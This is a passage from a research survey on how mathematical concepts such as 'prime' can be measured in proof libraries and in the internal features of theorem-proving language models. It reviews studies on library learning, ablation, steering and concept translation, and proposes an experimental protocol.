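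A much smaller set of new lemmas can also be useful. *REFACTOR* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network to pick out the parts of a Metamath proof that would make good theorems. On proofs it had not seen, the network recovered 19.6 per cent of the theorems that humans would use. It also extracted 16 new theorems from the existing library. Rewriting the library's proofs with these theorems made the proofs shorter, and each new theorem was used 733.5 times on average.

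They also trained a prover on the rewritten library, and it proved more test theorems than earlier systems, often by using the new theorems from that library. This evidence is valuable because it does not depend on counting symbols. It suggests that theorems that shorten known proofs can also help a system find other proofs. But it only shows which theorems the prover cites in its output, not how its activations represent them.

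Other systems learn reusable functions from programs. DreamCoder solves small programming tasks, looks for patterns that its solutions share, and turns them into functions for later tasks. Stitch searches for such patterns much faster. According to *AbstractBeam* (2024), Stitch starts with an empty pattern and fills in one operation at a time, producing patterns such as 3 + (_ − _). It favours patterns whose length multiplied by their number of occurrences is large. Filling in a gap makes a pattern longer but can never make it more common, so Stitch can stop extending many patterns early.

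*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022) reports that Stitch's functions made test programs between 2.55 and 11.57 times shorter on average, depending on the type of program. The runs took between 0.19 and 60.16 seconds. Stitch's libraries were usually as good as DreamCoder's or better, and took 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing time and about a hundredth of the memory.

DreamCoder's method is better at finding functions that take other functions as inputs. This could matter in mathematics, where such concepts are common. The derivative, for example, takes a function and produces another. Running Stitch on top of a system that rewrites programs into equivalent forms narrowed the gap and still used less than 2 per cent of the computing time.

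### Expanding a concept or forbidding it

To work out the total length of the proofs without a concept, we can replace each use of the concept with what it stands for. This measures how much the concept shortens the existing proofs. We can also forbid the concept and search for the shortest proofs that don't use it. Only this second method can show whether the concept was needed.

Avigad's theorem about sums of two squares illustrates the difference. Suppose the proof with Gaussian integers takes 90 symbols, including the definitions, and expanding the definitions in place makes it 150. By this test the Gaussian integers save 60 symbols. But if we forbid them and search, we may find the proof by school algebra, which might take only 40. The saving is then 40 − 90 = −50, although the Gaussian integers may still shorten other proofs in number theory by enough to make up for this.

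The expanded proof doesn't use the concept, but it may not be the shortest proof that avoids it. Expansion therefore gives only an upper limit on the saving we would find by forbidding the concept. A search for a shorter proof without the concept also gives only an upper limit if it stops early, because it may have missed one. Showing that a concept is needed requires proving that every alternative is long, which is hard even for simple systems. For example, Barkeshli and colleagues mention that nobody knows whether allowing abbreviations in the standard proof systems for propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") can shorten proofs by more than any polynomial factor.

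A ban on a concept also has to cover its equivalents. If we forbid "prime", a search could introduce "number with exactly two positive divisors" and carry on as before. It could also use the other definition of prime, a number greater than 1 that divides a product only if it divides one of the factors. We would have to decide whether to forbid that too, so we need some view of which concepts are the same before we can measure how much a concept shortens proofs.

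None of these studies carried out such a search across a library. Wernhard and Zombori's save-values and the unwrapped lengths for Mathlib both use expansion. Barkeshli and colleagues define efficiency using the minimum over all proofs, but don't calculate it for any theorem.

Programs that rewrite proofs could make the experiment more practical. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion weights to rewrite Lean proofs so that they use fewer steps or name fewer lemmas from the library. If the model finds a proof that avoids a lemma, the original author did not have to use it. But a rewritten proof may still depend on a lemma it doesn't name, because Lean's automation can use lemmas that do not appear in the text.

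### What the length depends on

A proof can be short when measured in source tokens but long when measured in references, because Lean's `simp` command is a single token in the source but can produce many references in the expanded proof. Aksenov and colleagues considered counting references but found that some items looked long only because of automation, so they count source tokens.

How we count matters most for concepts that save little. The argument with twelve uses saves 399 symbols if we count its header and 404 if we don't, so it is worth naming either way. A theorem with one use and no gaps has a save-value of zero in Wernhard and Zombori's count, but the value would be negative if the count included its name. Changing the formal system can have a much larger effect. Barkeshli and colleagues note that for some pairs of systems, translating proofs from one to the other can lengthen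 them faster than any computable function. Savings can therefore be compared only if they are measured in the same system and counted the same way.

Automation can also hide a saving completely. Suppose `simp` proves a result in one step by using a lemma about primes. If we delete the lemma and `simp` finds a longer route through other facts, the source is still one token long, so the measured saving is zero. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that a proof using `simp`, or the arithmetic command `omega`, may rely on many facts internally. The stronger the automation, the less we can learn from the source about what each concept contributes. Counting references would reveal some of these hidden uses, but would also include the many references that Lean inserts for internal purposes.

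How much a concept shortens a proof also depends on what the intended reader can already do without help. Barkeshli and colleagues observe that formal libraries contain many definitions and proofs that people find trivial, and that a superhuman AI mathematician might be satisfied with a two-page account of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

A concept can shorten proofs a lot without being interesting to mathematicians. Wernhard and Zombori discuss a 2010 project by Vyskočil, Stanovský and Urban, who invented definitions automatically to shorten the formulas in proofs. They found that mathematicians would rarely be interested in the results, and that learning new definitions takes human readers a lot of effort. Wernhard and Zombori argue that compressing the structure of proofs works better than compressing formulas, and cite the lemmas their program rediscovered. Those lemmas are reasonable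 evidence that the method finds some lemmas people want, but most of the new lemmas it ranked highest just combine two existing theorems.

One lemma that occurs often in proofs about the axiom of choice starts from the fact that, if *A* holds, a set *C* is strictly larger than some other set. It concludes that if *A*, *D* and *E* all hold, then *C* is not empty. The argument doesn't use *D* or *E*. The lemma is useful because formal proofs often include such unused conditions, but there would be no reason to state it in a textbook.

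The topic-by-topic compression of set.mm added 10,762 lemmas and reduced the library's size by 122,800 links, or about 11 links per lemma. If learning and remembering a lemma takes a reader more effort than reading 11 links of proof, the uncompressed library is better for that reader.

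## Testing whether an internal feature plays the concept's role

Dependency graphs and proof lengths describe what "prime" does in a library. To claim that a feature in a network plays the same role, we have to change the feature and see which mathematics the network can no longer do. The main causal interventions of this kind are ablation, patching and steering, and each can mislead without the right comparison.

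### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a feature. Suppose an SAE has the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and rebuilds the activation (2, 5) using strengths 3 and 2. The result is (1.8, 4.4), which leaves an error of (0.2, 0.6). To ablate the first feature, we set its strength to 0 and decode again, which gives (0, 2). Comparing the network's outputs for (0, 2) and (2, 5) would measure the effect of the SAE's error as well as the loss of the feature. We can avoid this by comparing the outputs for (0, 2) and (1.8, 4.4), or by adding the error back and comparing those for (0.2, 2.6) and (2, 5). *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses each method in a different experiment.

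Almost any ablation can lower accuracy, so we also need to remove other features that are active about as often and as strongly, and see whether accuracy falls as much. If removing a feature changes nothing, the network may not use it, or other features may carry the same information.

Patching copies part of an activation from one run into another. Suppose a network correctly answers "yes" to "Is 71 prime?" and "no" to "Is 91 prime?". We run it on 91 again, but set the candidate feature to the strength it had for 71. If the answer changes to "yes", the feature affects the network's answer about primality, and the last digit cannot explain the change because both numbers end in 1. As a control, we copy the strength from 81, which is also composite, and the answer should stay "no". We should also ask the patched network whether the number is greater than 80, since a patch that changes this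 answer has altered more than primality. A benchmark that Hoang and colleagues use has a similar check for cities. After a patch from Tokyo to Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan without changing its answers about the city's language or continent.

Steering changes an activation **x** to **x** + α*u*, where *u* is a direction and α sets the size of the change. This can produce activations that the network would never compute by itself, so researchers need to try several values of α and compare the results with those from random directions of the same length.

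### Steering models that write formal proofs

Kirtania and Iyer (2025), in *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, steered 7-billion-parameter models that write proofs in Lean. They collected pairs of prompts for the same proof step, one purely formal and one with an explanation in ordinary language, and kept about 7,400 pairs that led to different valid steps. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for the formal prompts from the average for the explained ones. They added this difference, with a steering strength of α = 0.8, at late layers where the two kinds of prompt produced noticeably different activations.

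On miniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems, all three models proved more theorems:

| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B | 26.6% | 28.1% |
| InternLM2-7B | 28.7% | 32.4% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 48.2% | 66.4% |

On the harder PutnamBench, StepProver went from solving 6 of the 657 Lean problems to solving 7, and InternLM2 stayed at 4. StepProver also solved one problem in another proof assistant, Rocq (formerly Coq), where it had solved none before.

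Steering raised the number of proofs found on miniF2F from 117 to 162, but Kirtania and Iyer's breakdown by proof length adds up to 128 proofs without steering, so the true gain may be smaller. They write that a comparison with random vectors confirmed that the direction mattered, but give no figures. The choice of layer made little difference. In a test with a different search budget, steering early, middle and late layers solved 49.5, 50.8 and 51.6 per cent of problems, a range of about five problems.

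This direction represents a way of working, not a mathematical concept, and the study does not measure functional role. Steered models wrote comments between the formal steps, and some comments were wrong even though the proofs were correct. Researchers could test how much the comments themselves help by asking an unsteered model to write them. The study's main value for testing concepts is its scoring method. Lean checks every proof, so researchers can measure how an intervention affects a model's mathematics without judging its prose.

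### Features whose effects change with the context

Hoang and colleagues asked whether removing the same feature has the same effect across different texts. They studied SAEs with about 65,000 features on one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they took up to 64 texts on which it was active, removed it as the model processed each text, and recorded how the model's scores for all possible next tokens changed.

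Hoang and colleagues looked for features whose removal has a single consistent effect across texts. They measured the cosine between a feature's effects in two texts, then averaged over all pairs of texts. If removing a feature lowers the score of "apple" by 2 in one text and by 4 in another, the cosine is 1 because both effects point in the same direction. If it lowers "apple" in one text and "car" in the other, the cosine is 0. They also looked for looser patterns, such as effects that lie along one line with opposite signs, or that can be described with only a few dimensions.

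One study compared value-like and pointer-like features. Value-like features are tied to fixed information, such as the country a city is in. Pointer-like features support an operation on whatever the text supplies, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. One task used to find these features has invented terms. After examples such as "Every storpist is a stopin", the model has to complete the same rule for a new individual, which it can do only by using the text.

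Removing the pointer-like features together reduced the model's accuracy. The researchers tested this for each of four tasks and three types of SAE, removing between 4 and 78 features at once, and accuracy always fell by more than the average for matched random sets. In one word-labelling task, removing nine features reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing random sets left it at 93.6 per cent on average. When the 239 selections were tested one at a time, only three had effects in a single consistent direction, and three more had effects that fitted in a few dimensions. Another 74 had diffuse effects, and the remaining 159 fitted none of these categories. Value-like features had low-dimensional effects more often, in 14 to 36 per cent of the cases with enough data, but a single consistent direction was also rare among them.

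These features concern copying, rules and facts about cities, and the results come from one layer of a small model, but they are still relevant to testing for "prime". What follows from a number being prime depends on the theorem at hand, so a feature that plays this role may well be pointer-like. It therefore makes more sense to look at which proofs fail when the feature is removed. We should not expect its removal to make the same tokens less likely every time, or one fixed steering direction to work in every proof.

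### Proofs near and far from the axiom of choice

Only a few studies relate activations to the dependency structure of proofs. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) does this for the graph of a single reasoning problem. A language model reads the problem and one statement from it, and a linear probe is fitted so that statements one level deeper in the graph get higher scores. Such a probe could show that activations carry information about how far a statement is from the starting assumptions. But a statement's position in one argument doesn't necessarily tell us anything about a concept's position in mathematics.

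*Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) uses Mathlib's dependency graph. In Lean, the axiom of choice lets us take an element from any non-empty type without specifying which one. The kernel tracks which results rely on the axiom, directly or through other results. Mendoza-Smith measures a theorem's distance from the axiom by the shortest chain of dependencies, whereas depth uses the longest.

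Mendoza-Smith trained a small transformer to fill in hidden tactics (commands in a Lean proof) in proofs that do not rely on the axiom. The transformer's input includes only the first word of each tactic, such as `intro` or `simp`. Averaging its activations over a proof gives an embedding of 128 numbers, and a proof's anomaly score is the average distance from its embedding to those of the five nearest training proofs. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen proof that relies on the axiom has a higher score than a randomly chosen proof that does not, so 0.5 is chance.

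| Distance from the axiom | Number of proofs | AUC from proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,680 | 0.847 |
| 3 | 8,686 | 0.736 |
| 4 | 8,299 | 0.648 |
| 5 | 4,393 | 0.598 |
| 9 or more | 872 | 0.507 |

A proof at distance 9 relies on the axiom only through a much earlier result, and its own steps look ordinary. Mendoza-Smith models this as a mixture in which a share λ of the proofs at each distance resemble direct uses of the axiom and the rest resemble proofs without it. If this is right, other measurements should decline in the same proportion as the AUC. For distances 4 to 6 the AUC is 0.625, which is 36 per cent of the way from 0.5 to 0.847. Another measurement is the share of proofs that fall outside the region containing the most typical 90 per cent of proofs without the axiom. This share is 10 per cent for proofs without the axiom and 43 per cent at distance 2, so the mixture model implies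 a share of about 22 per cent at distances 4 to 6. The measured share was 18 per cent.

Explicit words account for part of the signal. Tactics such as `by_contra`, which starts a proof by contradiction, appear in 67 per cent of the proofs at distance 2. Deleting these markers lowered the AUC at that distance from 0.847 to 0.754 but changed it by at most 0.008 at greater distances. A separate network trained on the theorems' statements had an AUC of 0.623 at distance 2 and 0.572 at distance 9 or more, so the subject of the theorems does not explain the steep decline. These results are good evidence that a network can pick up a trace of dependency structure that nobody labelled in its training data. But the study examined whole proofs and one axiom, not a feature for a concept, and did not intervene on the activations.

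Mendoza-Smith also ran automated provers on 251 theorems. Lean's search tactic `aesop` proved 20.0 per cent of those whose Mathlib proofs avoid the axiom but only 1.5 per cent of those whose proofs rely on it. When a neural network suggested the opening tactic, the figures rose to 22.0 and 4.5 per cent. Unlike the AUC, the success rate did not change smoothly with distance from the axiom, and for `aesop` it was close to zero at every distance. The gap may be partly due to the rules `aesop` searches, since it could not prove even the law of excluded middle (that every statement is either true or false) until Mendoza-Smith supplied the relevant lemma.

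Adding the anomaly score to proof length raised the AUC for predicting `aesop` failures by about 0.07. Within each group of theorems, however, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The score may therefore help mainly by indicating which group a theorem belongs to.

### Withholding tactics from a prover

Fan and DeDeo (2026), in *Ablation and the Meno*, use "ablation" to mean removing tactics from Lean, rather than changing a network's activations. Their system, Meno, uses Claude models to write an informal proof, divide it into steps and formalise them. Fan and DeDeo sorted Lean's tactics by the axioms each can introduce and found that 14 per cent can introduce the axiom of choice. Meno repeatedly proved three theorems with and without these tactics: Russell's paradox, the theorem that a set has more subsets than elements, and the completeness of the real numbers.

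To map the proofs, the researchers gave each one to another language model, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, and recorded its activation at the final token in layer 25. They then placed the proofs on a plane so that the distances between them matched the distances between the activations as closely as possible. The two sets of distances had correlations between 0.88 and 0.97. For each theorem, Terence Tao's own Lean proof lay far from all the machine-written ones, but with only one human proof per theorem, we can't tell whether the gap reflects human style in general or Tao's in particular.

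Withholding the tactics did not strongly affect where proofs lay on the map. Many proofs written without them were close to proofs written with them. Fan and DeDeo suggest that Meno's ordinary proofs often avoided the axiom anyway, and that for Russell's paradox the two kinds of proof are very similar in Lean. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Mendoza-Smith's, which compares thousands of proofs of different theorems. The map also doesn't show how the proofs were produced, because the model that read them did not write them.

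The experiment does offer a way to measure a concept's functional role. Meno can limit a prover to an approved list of lemmas, so researchers could forbid the concept's lemmas and see how the proofs change. Fan and DeDeo think a complete ban is probably impossible in Lean, so they aim only to make some routes harder. Even short proofs cost 50 cents to 3 dollars each, so a test on thousands of theorems would also be expensive.

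### Embeddings trained on dependencies

In *Towards Theorem Landscapes Beyond Citation Graphs*, Wei and Hu deliberately trained a network to encode dependencies between theorems. They first trained a language model to fill in missing words in 11.4 million theorem statements, then trained it further on about 223,000 pairs in which one theorem's proof refers to the other. The second stage moved the embeddings of the two theorems in each pair closer together.

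The trained network placed the theorems in new true pairs closer together than theorems from different papers, with an AUC of 0.991. The AUC was 0.923 for the network trained only on text and 0.806 for one trained on shuffled pairs. Theorems in a true pair come from the same paper, so their shared subject and notation could account for some of this. When both theorems in each false pair also came from the same paper, the trained network's AUC fell to 0.646, compared with 0.596 for the network trained on shuffled pairs.

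Because Wei and Hu trained the network on dependencies, its geometry cannot show that such structure arises on its own. The text-only network is the right one to check for that, but its result of 0.923 comes from the easier test. The embeddings also leave out the direction of a dependency, since the distance between a lemma and a theorem is the same both ways.

### A protocol for a "prime" feature

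No published study seems to have scored an internal feature directly by its concept's dependency position or by how much it shortens proofs. The new experiment proposed below would do so for "prime". Some of its steps have precedents, but nobody has run the whole experiment.

We need a language model that writes Lean proofs and has public weights. Park recommends fixing the versions, boundaries, level of detail and choice of proofs before measuring a dependency graph. We should also decide in advance how to measure length and which theorems to test, or we could later pick the graph that suits the result.

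To find candidates, we train a probe for primality and an SAE, and look for features that are active when proofs use primes. Features that recur across formal languages are better candidates. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used SAE features to match competition problems in Lean with the same problems in other systems, after removing names and comments and giving rare features more weight. It scored each match as 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. For HOL Light, the average score was 0.90 with SAE features, 0.74 with text matching and 0.54 with ordinary activations. For Metamath, SAE features averaged 0.66, only slightly better than the 0.62 for text matching. This matching depends on similarity, not role, so it only supplies candidates.

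Next, as in the "dravel" test, we replace `Nat.Prime` and the name of every lemma containing "prime" with nonsense names. The prompt gives the definition and the main lemmas, because the model cannot have memorised them under those names. The rule-completion task with "storpist" already used invented words, but applying the test to a mathematical feature is new. If the model still finds the proofs but the feature no longer activates, the feature tracks the name, and we can reject it.

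We then measure how this prover's proofs depend on "prime". We leave the network unchanged but withhold the definition of "prime", its lemmas and any equivalents we can identify. For each theorem, we record how often the proof fails and how much longer the successful proofs become. Fan and DeDeo's approved lists are a precedent for this method, but using it to profile one concept is new.

The central step, also new, is to restore the library and suppress the feature while the model writes its proofs. The test theorems should separate the role of "prime" from its name:

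| | Usual proof relies on "prime" | Usual proof does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Statement names it** | If a prime divides *ab*, it divides *a* or *b*. | For every prime *p*, *p* + 1 is greater than *p*. |
| **Statement does not** | If *a*² divides *b*², then *a* divides *b*. | If *a* divides *b* and *b* divides *c*, then *a* divides *c*. |

Each cell needs many theorems, and the cells should be equally difficult for the unchanged model. The profile from the ban shows which theorems really belong on the left. For instance, one can prove the example about squares by comparing prime factorisations, but also by using greatest common divisors.

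Suppose the model proves 60 per cent of the theorems in every cell before the intervention. If suppressing the feature reduces this to 20 and 30 per cent in the left column but only to 57 and 58 per cent in the right, the failures depend on the concept's role. If it reduces both cells in the top row to 25 per cent and leaves the bottom row unchanged, they depend on the concept's name. As in Hoang and colleagues' experiments, we should repeat the test with about 20 random sets of similarly active features. We should also suppress a feature for a neighbouring concept such as "coprime", which should impair proofs of results like the Chinese remainder theorem more.

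The failures need not extend to every descendant of "prime" in the dependency graph. A prover can cite unique factorisation by name without working with primes, much as proofs that depend only distantly on the axiom of choice look ordinary. So we should expect the effect to weaken with distance, unless we also withhold the lemmas in between.

To measure whether suppressing a feature lengthens the model's proofs, we should compare only theorems that it proves both with and without suppression. Suppose its proofs of three theorems take 10, 12 and 50 tokens, and after suppression it proves only the first two, in 14 and 18. The average over all its proofs falls from 24 to 16, although both remaining proofs became longer. The average over the first two theorems rises from 11 to 16. This increase corresponds to the saving *L*(without) − *L*(with), except that we suppress a feature instead of removing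 a definition and do not count the definition's length.

Finally, we compare the effects of suppression and the ban for each theorem. If the feature plays the role of "prime", both should generally hurt the model's performance most on the same theorems. The match need not be exact, because banning lemmas also removes text that the model could have cited.

We cannot identify the feature with the concept "prime" if suppressing it harms performance on theorems that rely on the concept no more than on equally difficult theorems that don't, or no more than suppressing random features does. The identification also fails if the harm depends on whether the word "prime" appears rather than on whether the concept is used. If performance falls equally on everything that uses "divides", the feature represents something broader than "prime". If suppression has no effect at all but the ban does, we can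 reject the claim that the model needs this feature to work with primes. The model may still have the concept, spread over other features, so we would have to repeat the test on groups of features before concluding that it lacks the concept.

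## Concepts that may have no human counterpart

The proposed test for "prime" starts from a concept people already have. But a feature might pass every control and change which proofs a model finds, yet match no concept in any library or textbook. It might represent a concept that nobody has named yet, or one that nobody could understand.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the concepts that a machine has and people lack into two kinds. People could learn some of them with effort, a good explanation or a translation. The rest are alien concepts, which affect the model's computation but which nobody can effectively translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to a network's behaviour.

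The strong form of the conjecture is that people could understand everything important to the behaviour of certain kinds of intelligence, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory; the weak form is that they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave open which kinds of intelligence the conjecture covers. They compare it to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. The comparison is not very reassuring, because someone could carry out all of a network's multiplications by hand without learning why its answer is right. They argue only that attempts to explain networks depend on some version of the conjecture, which is a reason to hope it is true but not evidence for it.

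In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that a network could make far more distinctions than people could ever describe. For example, 300 neurons that are each on or off have about 10⁹⁰ possible states. Any set of these states is a possible property, and we could specify most such sets only by listing their states. But most of these sets are arbitrary, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that which ones a trained network uses is an empirical question. Any distinction that a network does compute has a finite description in its weights, but counting the possible distinctions can't tell us whether it also has a short description that people can use.

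Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers mostly search networks using labels for familiar concepts, so the mostly familiar concepts they find are not a fair sample of what networks represent. They propose looking for structures that recur, have reproducible effects when changed, and have no stable description in words. This would produce candidates, but a feature that mixes several ordinary concepts could also meet all three conditions.

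### Translating between two accounts of lattices

To decide whether an unfamiliar concept is a familiar one in disguise, we need a standard for translation. Hadari and Koberda define a partial translation between two mathematical languages as a pair of maps, one in each direction, that each cover a chosen set of statements. Let τ be the map from the first language to the second. For any premises Γ and conclusion φ that it covers,

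φ follows from Γ in the first language exactly when τ(φ) follows from τ(Γ) in the second.

The same must hold for the map in the other direction. Translating a statement there and back must also give something provably equivalent to the original.

Lattices are a good example because mathematicians define them in two ways. In the language of order, a lattice is an ordered set in which every two elements have a meet and a join. The other language has no symbol for order, only the operations ∧ (meet) and ∨ (join), which obey laws such as *x* ∧ *y* = *y* ∧ *x* and *x* ∧ (*x* ∨ *y*) = *x*. We can translate as follows:

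| Order | Operations |
|---|---|
| *x* ≤ *y* | *x* ∧ *y* = *x* |
| *z* is the largest element below both *x* and *y* | *z* = *x* ∧ *y* |
| *z* is the smallest element above both *x* and *y* | *z* = *x* ∨ *y* |

If the order is divisibility, "4 divides 12" becomes "the greatest common divisor of 4 and 12 is 4".

In the language of order, *x* ≤ *z* follows from *x* ≤ *y* and *y* ≤ *z*. The translated premises are *x* ∧ *y* = *x* and *y* ∧ *z* = *y*, and the translated conclusion follows from them:

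*x* ∧ *z* = (*x* ∧ *y*) ∧ *z* = *x* ∧ (*y* ∧ *z*) = *x* ∧ *y* = *x*.

The translation must also not create new consequences. Translating every statement as *x* = *x* would preserve all the existing consequences, but it would also make every statement follow from every other.

For the round trip, we start with *x* ≤ *y*, translate it as *x* ∧ *y* = *x*, and translate that back using the second row of the table. This gives three conditions: *x* is below *x*, *x* is below *y*, and anything below both *x* and *y* is below *x*. The first and third always hold, so the result is equivalent to *x* ≤ *y*, though longer.

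These conditions are not sufficient. A translation that renders *x* ≤ *y* as *x* ∨ *y* = *x* and exchanges meet and join throughout would also meet them, which is the problem of duals again. A translation can also preserve every consequence while changing a concept's place in the dependency graph. We define meet from order in the first language and order from meet in the second, so the arrow between them reverses. Hadari and Koberda therefore require a comparison of concepts to also translate the relevant relationships between them. Organisation can differ even without new concepts, as when AI proofs of Euclid's propositions cite different items from the same list.

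The definition applies to explicit statements, not to activations. To use it on a feature, researchers would first have to find out which inferences the feature contributes to.

### When a search for a translation fails

A mathematics that has only multiplication of positive whole numbers cannot express addition. To see why, suppose we swap the 2s and 3s in every number's prime factorisation, so that 4 = 2 × 2 becomes 9 = 3 × 3. True statements about multiplication stay true, but 2 + 2 = 4 becomes 3 + 3 = 9, which is false. So no formula that uses only multiplication can express *x* + *y* = *z*.

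This argument rules out only translations that keep every number the same, so it doesn't prove that addition is missing. If we let 2ⁿ stand for *n*, addition becomes multiplication, and 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 × 8 = 32. We can therefore prove that a concept is absent only relative to the translations we allow. For this reason, Hadari and Koberda give each comparison one of three results: present, absent or unresolved.

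A failed search for a human translation of a network's concept cannot establish that the concept is alien, which makes Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture hard to refute. Researchers have limited time and ability, and the right translation may need a change of variable that nobody has tried. For example, networks that multiply modulo *p* seemed to need every frequency until researchers looked for waves in the exponents. A translation may also exist but make proofs so long that nobody can check them.

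Nobody can compare two kinds of mathematics from a neutral position. Hadari and Koberda point out that any person or AI system making the comparison already has a language, methods of reasoning and views about which differences matter. One mathematician might accept the powers of 2 as a version of addition, while another might object that they leave out what addition is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are sparse and correspond to directions. Handing the comparison to an AI system trained on human mathematics would not remove such assumptions.

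### Concepts that recur

Some concepts may tend to emerge wherever anyone develops mathematics. Hadari and Koberda call a concept an attractor if recognisable versions of it keep appearing in mathematical communities that develop independently from different starting points. They propose creating many isolated communities of AI systems with different training data, architectures, goals and rules of reasoning, then comparing the concepts that emerge. If nearly all of them developed something like group theory, that would need an explanation.

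The measured frequency of a concept depends on the translations. Suppose 100 communities reach the same goal, and we find a concept in 45 of them, rule it out in 5 and cannot decide about the other 50. The rate is 90 per cent among the conclusive cases, but the true rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 45 to 95 per cent. Hadari and Koberda therefore want researchers to report the unresolved cases too. They also note that finding a concept in every community in a finite experiment would not prove that the concept is necessary.

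Shared training data can by itself make the same concept recur across models. If a hundred language models all use the concept of a group, they may all have learned it from the same textbooks. Telling the models to forget the concept would not return them to the state of a model that had never learned it. Researchers could train models only on mathematics written before a certain date, but Hadari and Koberda warn that later knowledge might still leak in and that shared architectures could favour the same concepts. They suggest starting with something smaller, such as communities that use different vocabularies and kinds of memory to study finite graphs.

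The networks trained on group operations learn from arbitrary symbols, so shared text can't explain why they repeatedly develop similar structures in their activations. Their similar architectures and the same kind of task might. Their size matters too, since according to Wu and colleagues, the networks more often learned representations that needed fewer neurons. Hadari and Koberda use the term "resource-dependent attractor" for a concept whose recurrence depends on limits such as network size.

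### Recovering ideas of homology

In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI system could rediscover a known concept from data. Euler observed that a polyhedron with *V* vertices, *E* edges and *F* faces satisfies *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. For a tetrahedron, 4 − 6 + 4 = 2. A picture frame, which has a hole, gives 0 instead. Mathematicians eventually explained the difference with homology, which uses algebra to measure the shape of a space. For a surface, homology gives three numbers, *b*₀, *b*₁ and *b*₂. The number of separate pieces is *b*₀, while *b*₁ is 0 for a sphere and 2 for a surface like the picture frame, and *b*₂ is 1 for both. In general, *V* − *E* + *F* = *b*₀ − *b*₁ + *b*₂.

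The system's data were triangulated surfaces, each represented by two matrices that record how edges meet vertices and how triangles meet edges. One agent controlled a program that searched for formulas to fit the data, and a second, sceptical agent chose which surfaces the first could use. A prover then tried to prove each conjecture in Lean. The first agent earned its largest reward for a provable statement that passed some simple checks, and the second lost the same amount. The first also earned a small reward for longer statements. Neither agent received a reward for using homology or compressing proofs.

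The formulas could contain arithmetic and logical symbols and the dimensions, ranks and nullities of the matrices. Ranks and nullities are standard quantities in linear algebra. For a tetrahedron, the first matrix has nullity 3 and the second has rank 3, so *b*₁ = 3 − 3 = 0. The system had to find *b*₁, but this took only one subtraction, and *b*₂ was already one of the nullities it received.

Aggarwal and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On data containing only spheres and tori (surfaces with one hole), the results were:

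| Version | Statements using *V* − *E* + *F* | Statements using *b*₁ | Proven statements using either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.5% | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| No reward for provability | 2.4% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| No sceptical agent | 2.4% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| Formula search alone, with random settings | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Proof feedback made *b*₁ more common but hardly affected *V* − *E* + *F*. This resembles the history, in which Euler found his formula by looking at examples and homology came partly from later attempts at proof. The uncertainty estimates come from resampling the evaluation episodes, so they don't measure how much the results would change if the agents were retrained.

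The system's statements were weaker than the textbook results. One is that *V* − *E* + *F* is nonzero for a connected surface with *b*₁ = 0 and *b*₂ = 1, when the value is actually 2. Another gives the value as 2 but assumes that *b*₁ is both 0 and 2, so it is trivially true. On data that included surfaces in several pieces, the system proved that if *V* − *E* + *F* = *b*₂, then *b*₀ = *b*₁. Aggarwal and colleagues accept this last result as relating the two definitions, which was the task, but none of the notable statements they list gives the general identity.

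The formula search did not learn from textbooks, so memorised text cannot explain the result. But people who knew about homology chose the surfaces, matrices and quantities, which made the concept much easier to find, so the study is limited evidence that homology is an attractor. It also covers explicit formulas and their use in provable statements, but not whether the concepts appear in the activations of the networks that control the agents.

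### Unfamiliar concepts in chess programs

Some evidence from activations comes from chess rather than mathematics. The program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games, so it could not have copied its concepts from people. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its activations for directions that separated the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They kept those that seemed unlike what occurs in human games and that another network could learn from example positions.

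Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in a set of positions. They studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts, then tried new positions. All four did better the second time. Practice may explain some of the improvement, as may chance, since there were only four players. The players may also have learned useful cues instead of AlphaZero's own concepts. Still, the result suggests that people can learn something from concepts they had not named.

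It is weaker evidence about whether alien concepts are rare, because the researchers had already discarded the directions that another network could not learn from examples, and any alien concepts might well have been among them.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) looked for human strategic concepts, such as control of the centre, in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. It reports that these concepts were recognised with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones, and it describes the deeper representations as alien. The drop in accuracy is not enough to support that conclusion. A human concept may become harder to detect without an incomprehensible one replacing it, because the network may discard information that is no longer useful as it gets closer to choosing a move, or store it in a form that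 is harder to read.

### Whether looking inside a network yields mathematical insight

Hadari and Koberda doubt that we can gain mathematical insight by inspecting a language model's internal operations. They compare this to trying to understand someone's intellectual life by observing the physical processes in their brain. They would rather run experiments on the mathematics that AI systems produce.

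Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that knowing all of a network's weights does not amount to understanding it. But they point out that researchers can repeat an experiment on a network exactly and change any activation as precisely as they like, which nobody can do with a brain. They hope such work will let people learn what machines have learned. Otherwise, they fear, people may end up living in a world built on knowledge that no human understands.

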